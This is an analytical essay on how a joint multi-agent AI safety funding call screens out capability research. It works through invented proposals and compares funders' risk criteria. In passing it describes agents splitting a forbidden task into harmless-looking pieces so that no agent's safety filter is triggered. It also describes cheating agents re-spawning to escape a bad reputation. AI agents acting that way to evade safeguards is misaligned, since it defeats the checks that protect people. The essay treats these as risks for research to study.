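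The clause may be partly a way of dividing work between programmes, and the funders may not have meant it to guard against dangerous research at all. They give three reasons for their exclusions as a whole, none of which is about harm: other channels already cover the topic, it concerns individual agents, or it falls outside the call's technical, system-level focus. Schmidt Sciences, for example, has a separate programme on AI agents. It also ran a larger call in 2026 on trustworthy AI, with grants of up to $5 million or more, and Oregon State University's *2026 science of trustworthy ai grant* lists multi-agent risks among its aims. The clause would still keep some capability research out of the joint call, but reviewers who see it as a question of topic have less reason to look for hidden dangers in the projects that pass.

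### An agent marketplace testbed

Four invented proposals show how much a proposal's eligibility depends on what reviewers consider its primary contribution. In the first, a team wants to build a simulated market in which 1,000 agents trade machine parts for a simulated year. This would almost certainly be in scope, because the main product is an environment and CAIF and Google DeepMind both give virtual marketplaces as an example of what they want.

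Reviewers could still disagree about the scoring. If the market ranks agents by profit, it is well suited to training better traders. If it reports price-fixing, fraud and shortages, AI developers can still train agents in it, but they will see when a profitable agent harms the market. A strict reviewer might say that the profit-ranked version aims primarily at capability, while a more lenient one would reply that nobody can study a market without recording profits.

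The funders want testbeds to be safe and secure, so that researchers can study dangerous group behaviour while keeping it contained. This rule doesn't stop anyone from using a testbed to train agents for sale. The demand for realism probably makes such use more attractive, since skills an agent learns in a realistic market are more likely to work in a real one.

The funders also suggest making large simulations affordable with distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. This technique could spread well beyond safety research. If a faithful copy costs a twentieth as much to run, a safety researcher can simulate 20 times as many agents on the same budget, but a company can also run 20 times as many agents for any purpose. The clause would not exclude such a project, because the team's main contribution would be a better simulation.

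### A reputation system that raises task completion

The second team wants to build a reputation system for agents that hire other agents. It has run a small trial, with these results for every 100 jobs:

| Outcome | Without reputations | With reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 60 | 75 |
| Failed because of fraud | 10 | 4 |
| Failed for other reasons | 30 | 21 |

Of the 15 extra completed jobs, six come from less fraud and nine from matching jobs to more competent agents. Counted in jobs, the system is mostly a way of getting more work done. But if each fraud costs the victim £100 and each ordinary failure costs £10, the system prevents £600 of losses from fraud and only £90 of other losses, so it looks mostly like a safety measure.

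Both descriptions are accurate, and the clause gives reviewers no measure for deciding which contribution is primary. The applicants could strengthen the safety case by planning attacks on the system before they build it. In one such attack, a cheating agent would abandon its bad reputation and return as a fresh copy. The applicants need to address this anyway, because the funders also exclude proposals that apply human reputation systems to agents without considering how easily agents can be copied.

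The proposal is probably out of scope if the applicants lead with the 15 extra jobs and add a page on fraud at the end, but probably in scope if they lead with fraud, even though they might build the same system either way. Reviewers are supposed to look past the presentation ("regardless of framing"), but in a case like this they have little else to judge by except how the team plans to spend its time and money.

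### A commitment protocol

The third team wants to design a protocol that lets agents make binding commitments. This is a general cooperative capability by almost any definition, yet the funders explicitly ask for work on credible commitment. The best explanation is that they count preventing conflict or broken agreements as a clear safety motivation.

One method they suggest is for an agent to delegate a decision to a simpler agent whose code others can check. A seller could promise delivery by delegating to a program that must ship the part as soon as the money arrives. But the seller could also delegate the negotiation to a program that can't accept less than £99. Once the buyer has read the code, it knows that haggling is pointless, and it pays £99 if its limit is £100 and it has no other supplier.

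The funders are especially interested in mutually conditional commitments, which are safer in this respect. If a commitment takes effect only when both agents sign it, the seller can offer a binding contract at £99 but can't use the protocol to bind itself to refuse £90. The buyer loses nothing by declining to sign and making another offer.

They also want commitments that people can revoke in a way others can verify. The effects of this are more mixed. If the seller's owner can withdraw the stubborn program at any time, the buyer has a reason to hold out for a lower price. But if the owner can withdraw the delivery program just as easily, the buyer has less reason to pay in advance.

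One reviewer could reasonably call the protocol capability advancement because it lets agents make deals they couldn't make before, while another could see it as protection against cheating. They would learn more from asking whether the protocol supports one-sided threats. Neither sentence of the clause addresses such threats, but the funders' own research agenda would give reviewers grounds to ask about them.

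The clause might matter less here than the funders' preference for research that tests and strengthens existing systems. The funders think new infrastructure meant to replace established systems is less likely to succeed. A team that adds mutual commitments to a protocol already in use therefore has a better chance than one that designs a new protocol.

### A study of emergent collective capabilities

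The last team wants to find out whether a group of agents can do something dangerous that no single agent can do reliably. The funders ask for this research directly. One of their examples is a group that splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, so that no piece triggers an agent's safety filter.

A good study has to distinguish real teamwork from many separate attempts. Suppose one agent has a 2% chance of finding a particular security flaw. If 100 agents search without communicating, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is

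$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87.$$

A success rate of 87% would therefore not be evidence of a new collective ability. If the same agents found the flaw 97% of the time when they could talk to each other, communication would have added ten percentage points.

This proposal easily satisfies the clause, because it would mainly produce knowledge about a danger. But the team may also discover which way of organising 100 agents works best. The funders want models that predict how collective capabilities vary with the number of agents, how they connect and what tools they have. Regulators could use such a model to predict when a group is about to become dangerous, but a developer could also use it to build a more effective group.

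The study may therefore cause more general-capability spillover than the reputation system, though reviewers are more likely to argue about the latter. A careful reviewer could ask the team to publish its warning signs in full and the most effective arrangements in less detail, but the clause doesn't require this.

### Eight considerations and no risk criterion

The funders say they will evaluate proposals as a whole. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight key considerations, most of which resemble one of the foundation's usual five criteria.

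| CAIF's criterion | Closest consideration in the joint call |
|---|---|
| Impact | Potential impact |
| Tractability | Feasibility and scope; team expertise |
| Neglectedness | Philanthropic fit |
| Risk | None |
| Cost-effectiveness | Cost appropriateness |
| None | Research agenda fit; scientific quality; funder-specific considerations |

A project has good philanthropic fit if a market, coordination or incentive failure makes it unlikely that commercial interests will solve the problem. Neglectedness is broader because it depends on whether anyone at all would do very similar work soon. If a government is about to pay for the marketplace testbed, the project isn't neglected but could still have excellent philanthropic fit. The testbed would be neglected but have poor fit if a company could profit from it but hasn't thought of it.

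Like neglectedness, philanthropic fit does not rule out spillover, because a project that no company would fund can still produce a method that companies want. The funders accept this to some extent, since they exclude commercial product development but welcome both open tools and foundational work that may have later applications.

The missing risk criterion is a real change, but reviewers can still consider harm because the list of criteria isn't exhaustive. They could also give a dangerous project a low mark for impact. That would be slightly awkward, because a project can qualify by advancing scientific understanding relevant to the call, and knowledge of how to organise 100 agents would do that even if people misused it.

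The funders may also attach conditions to an award after selecting a project, such as asking the last team to withhold its most effective arrangements. Such conditions partly replace the half of CAIF's risk criterion on precautions. But a condition is a weaker safeguard than a review question, because somebody has to notice the danger first, and by then the funders have already decided they want the project.

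### What changes when the screen moves into the scope

With a written rule, a team whose main aim is faster agents knows not to apply. A team that is unsure could ask Schmidt Sciences, which runs the call and held two webinars for applicants. Under CAIF's usual process, applicants know that reviewers will consider risk but have to guess how much is too much.

A scope rule is also easier for several funders to share. CAIF was founded to advance cooperative capabilities, ARIA wants new forms of coordination, and Google DeepMind builds AI systems, so they might never agree on how dangerous a particular commitment protocol is. They can more easily agree to exclude projects without a clear safety purpose. The rule also makes a proposal that fails it ineligible regardless of its other strengths, whereas in a scoring system a very good mark for impact might make up for a bad mark for risk.

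But the rule doesn't limit how much capability gain an admitted project can produce, because "primary" only compares contributions within one proposal. Suppose each unit of capability gain does as much harm as three units of safety benefit do good. A big project that produces 100 units of safety benefit and 40 of capability gain has a net effect of $100-120=-20$, and a small one that produces 3 and 4 has a net effect of $3-12=-9$. The rule admits the big project, because safety is its main contribution, and excludes the small one, which would do less than half as much net harm. A reviewer who assessed risk separately could reject both.

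The rule could also exclude work that CAIF's original principle favours, such as a skill that helps agents reach fair agreements almost everywhere but is useless for threats. This could happen if the researchers who developed the skill describe it only as a better way to cooperate. They could avoid exclusion by explaining which dangerous failures it prevents, so the rule mainly disadvantages researchers who don't know what safety funders want to hear.

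The change also makes the screen harder to study, because researchers who read the rule and decide not to apply never appear among the rejections. Even if the funders published their reasons for every rejection, outsiders wouldn't know how many capability projects the rule had deterred.

CAIF could have kept both screens. The scope clause would exclude projects that are mainly about capability, and one extra review consideration could cover harmful by-products of the rest. The gap most likely arose because four organisations had to agree on a short list, although none of them has explained it publicly.

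### Google DeepMind's part in the call

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives two main reasons for joining the call. The company expects that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with each other, and it thinks no laboratory can make that safe alone. It also wants independent researchers to contribute, so that safety standards are transparent and work for everyone.

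A developer can improve the screening, since its staff may recognise the record-keeping trick that an academic reviewer would miss. The rules also limit how directly a company can profit. For-profit organisations can't lead projects, though they can take part as partners, and researchers normally keep the intellectual property they create. The call also excludes capability research, so it would be an unlikely way for Google DeepMind to get such research cheaply.

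The company does have a commercial interest in the rest of the agenda. People won't let agents spend their money until they trust the systems those agents use, so better identity checks and reputations would help create a market for agents. That interest mostly matches the public's, but the two could conflict over the speed of deployment. Critch's old objection to multi-agent research was that it would help companies deploy fleets of interacting machines sooner.

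The choice of topics also deserves some suspicion. The funders exclude technical work on concentration of power and on inequality between those who can deploy powerful agents and those who can't. They describe this work as a distinct agenda, which is fair, since it could easily fill its own call. But its conclusions might be unwelcome to a large AI company. No public evidence suggests that Google DeepMind asked for the exclusion.

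Perhaps the most practical worry is who can read the proposals. The parties supporting the call consider applications jointly, and applicants keep ownership of their ideas, according to the published answers to applicants' questions. But those answers don't cover which partners' staff can read a proposal, or what happens if its method would be useful to a partner. An unfunded capability idea could still spread if a reviewer remembers it.

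OpenAI took a more distant role when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI said its money would not influence how the fund chose projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the fund has an expert advisory board and many other backers, including Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA.

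That arrangement protects better against conflicts of interest but loses some of the developer's knowledge. The partners in the joint call could get much of both benefits by letting Google DeepMind's experts comment on whether a method would advance capabilities, while the charities and ARIA make the decisions. They may already do something like this, but they haven't said how they divide the work of selection.

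### No awards yet, and what ARIA funds elsewhere

The funders planned to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026. Neither the Cooperative AI Foundation nor its partners had announced any awards by early October, so nobody can yet compare the clause with a real decision.

ARIA's programme on agent coordination, Scaling Trust, gives some idea of what one partner chooses to fund when the clause doesn't apply. The programme has nearly £50 million, several times the joint call's budget, and its thesis was one of three papers that inspired the call. It aims to let AI agents "coordinate securely on our behalf", both online and in the physical world. That is a cooperative capability with security built in, so it is hard to say which is primary.

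ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects that build tools, and describes two more teams that work on theory. Several would probably pass the clause:

- Amanda Prorok at Cambridge leads a project that embeds watermarks in the movements of robots, as a way of certifying what controls them.
- Tariq Elahi at Edinburgh is working on the security of new protocols for multi-agent systems.
- One of the theory teams studies models that learn to produce a checkable proof alongside each answer.

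The hardest case is ProtoSage and ProtoBench, a project by Peter Gilbert of the RDI Foundation. Its subtitle begins "Developing and evaluating agent capabilities". Those capabilities are reverse-engineering, auditing and verifying cryptographic protocols, the rules that let computers exchange secrets and prove who they are. An agent that finds a flaw in a protocol can help the protocol's designers fix it or help a thief exploit it.

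The joint call's clause would require this project's safety purpose to be central from the start. Auditing is a good candidate, since agents that trade with strangers depend on these protocols. A reviewer might still decide that the project's primary contribution is an agent with better reverse-engineering skills. Under CAIF's original principle, a reviewer would separately ask whether defenders would gain more from the agent than attackers would.

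That question is more pressing because ARIA makes everything in Scaling Trust open-source by default. This lets outsiders inspect and repair the tools, but it also lets anyone use them. Another team, at the company Matta, will provide others with data on autonomous manufacturing. Developers may find the data valuable for training robots whose tasks involve no trust or cooperation.

ARIA will also run a competition, the Arena, in which agents and tools face open-ended tasks and deliberate attacks. This is an advantage over a contest that rewards only performance, because the attacks make it harder to win with an agent that is merely fast. But entrants will still have good reason to make their agents more capable, and also better at attacking if the rules reward that.

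A researcher whom the joint call rejects for being too focused on capability may still get funding from Scaling Trust, which awards new grants every quarter. So one partner's exclusion doesn't necessarily stop a project, even within the partnership. The two policies can be consistent, because ARIA is a public agency that wants secure coordination to exist, while the joint call funds work on understanding and controlling its risks.

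### The 2027 PhD fellowship keeps the risk question

The Cooperative AI Foundation has kept a separate risk criterion in a much smaller programme of its own, the *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. The fellowship gives students $7,000 a year for conferences and computing power, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. Their research must concern multi-agent or cooperation problems, be potentially relevant to the most advanced AI systems, and aim to make a major contribution to "societally beneficial AI development".

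CAIF also says it will judge each research proposal on impact, tractability, neglectedness and risk. Under risk, it repeats the earlier concern about "more dangerous systems" and asks, "Can you mitigate such risks?" This is clearer than the 2025 grant guidelines, which left applicants to infer that reviewers would look for precautions. Students who read the page will know to address mitigation in their two-page proposals.

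CAIF asks about danger when students apply for its fellowship, which pays $7,600 a year, but the joint call doesn't, even though its grants go up to $1 million. The question is more necessary for the fellowship in one respect, because CAIF accepts strong fellowship proposals on any multi-agent or cooperation problem and has no capability exclusion there to remove the obvious cases. CAIF also sets the fellowship's rules alone, whereas it had to agree on the joint call's rules with three other organisations.

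Competition should make the capabilities question easier to enforce than it was in the 2024 grant rounds, when the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) received too few good proposals. In the fellowship's previous round, CAIF chose 14 fellows from 240 applications and remarked on the number of high-quality proposals.

The question about risk is less useful after the first year. Fellows can easily extend their support if CAIF has the money and their research stays focused on cooperative AI, even if the work doesn't exactly match the original proposal. A student could start by measuring how often agents keep their promises and end up training agents that make better threats. That would still be cooperative AI research, so CAIF would have to ask about risk again at each extension to catch the change.
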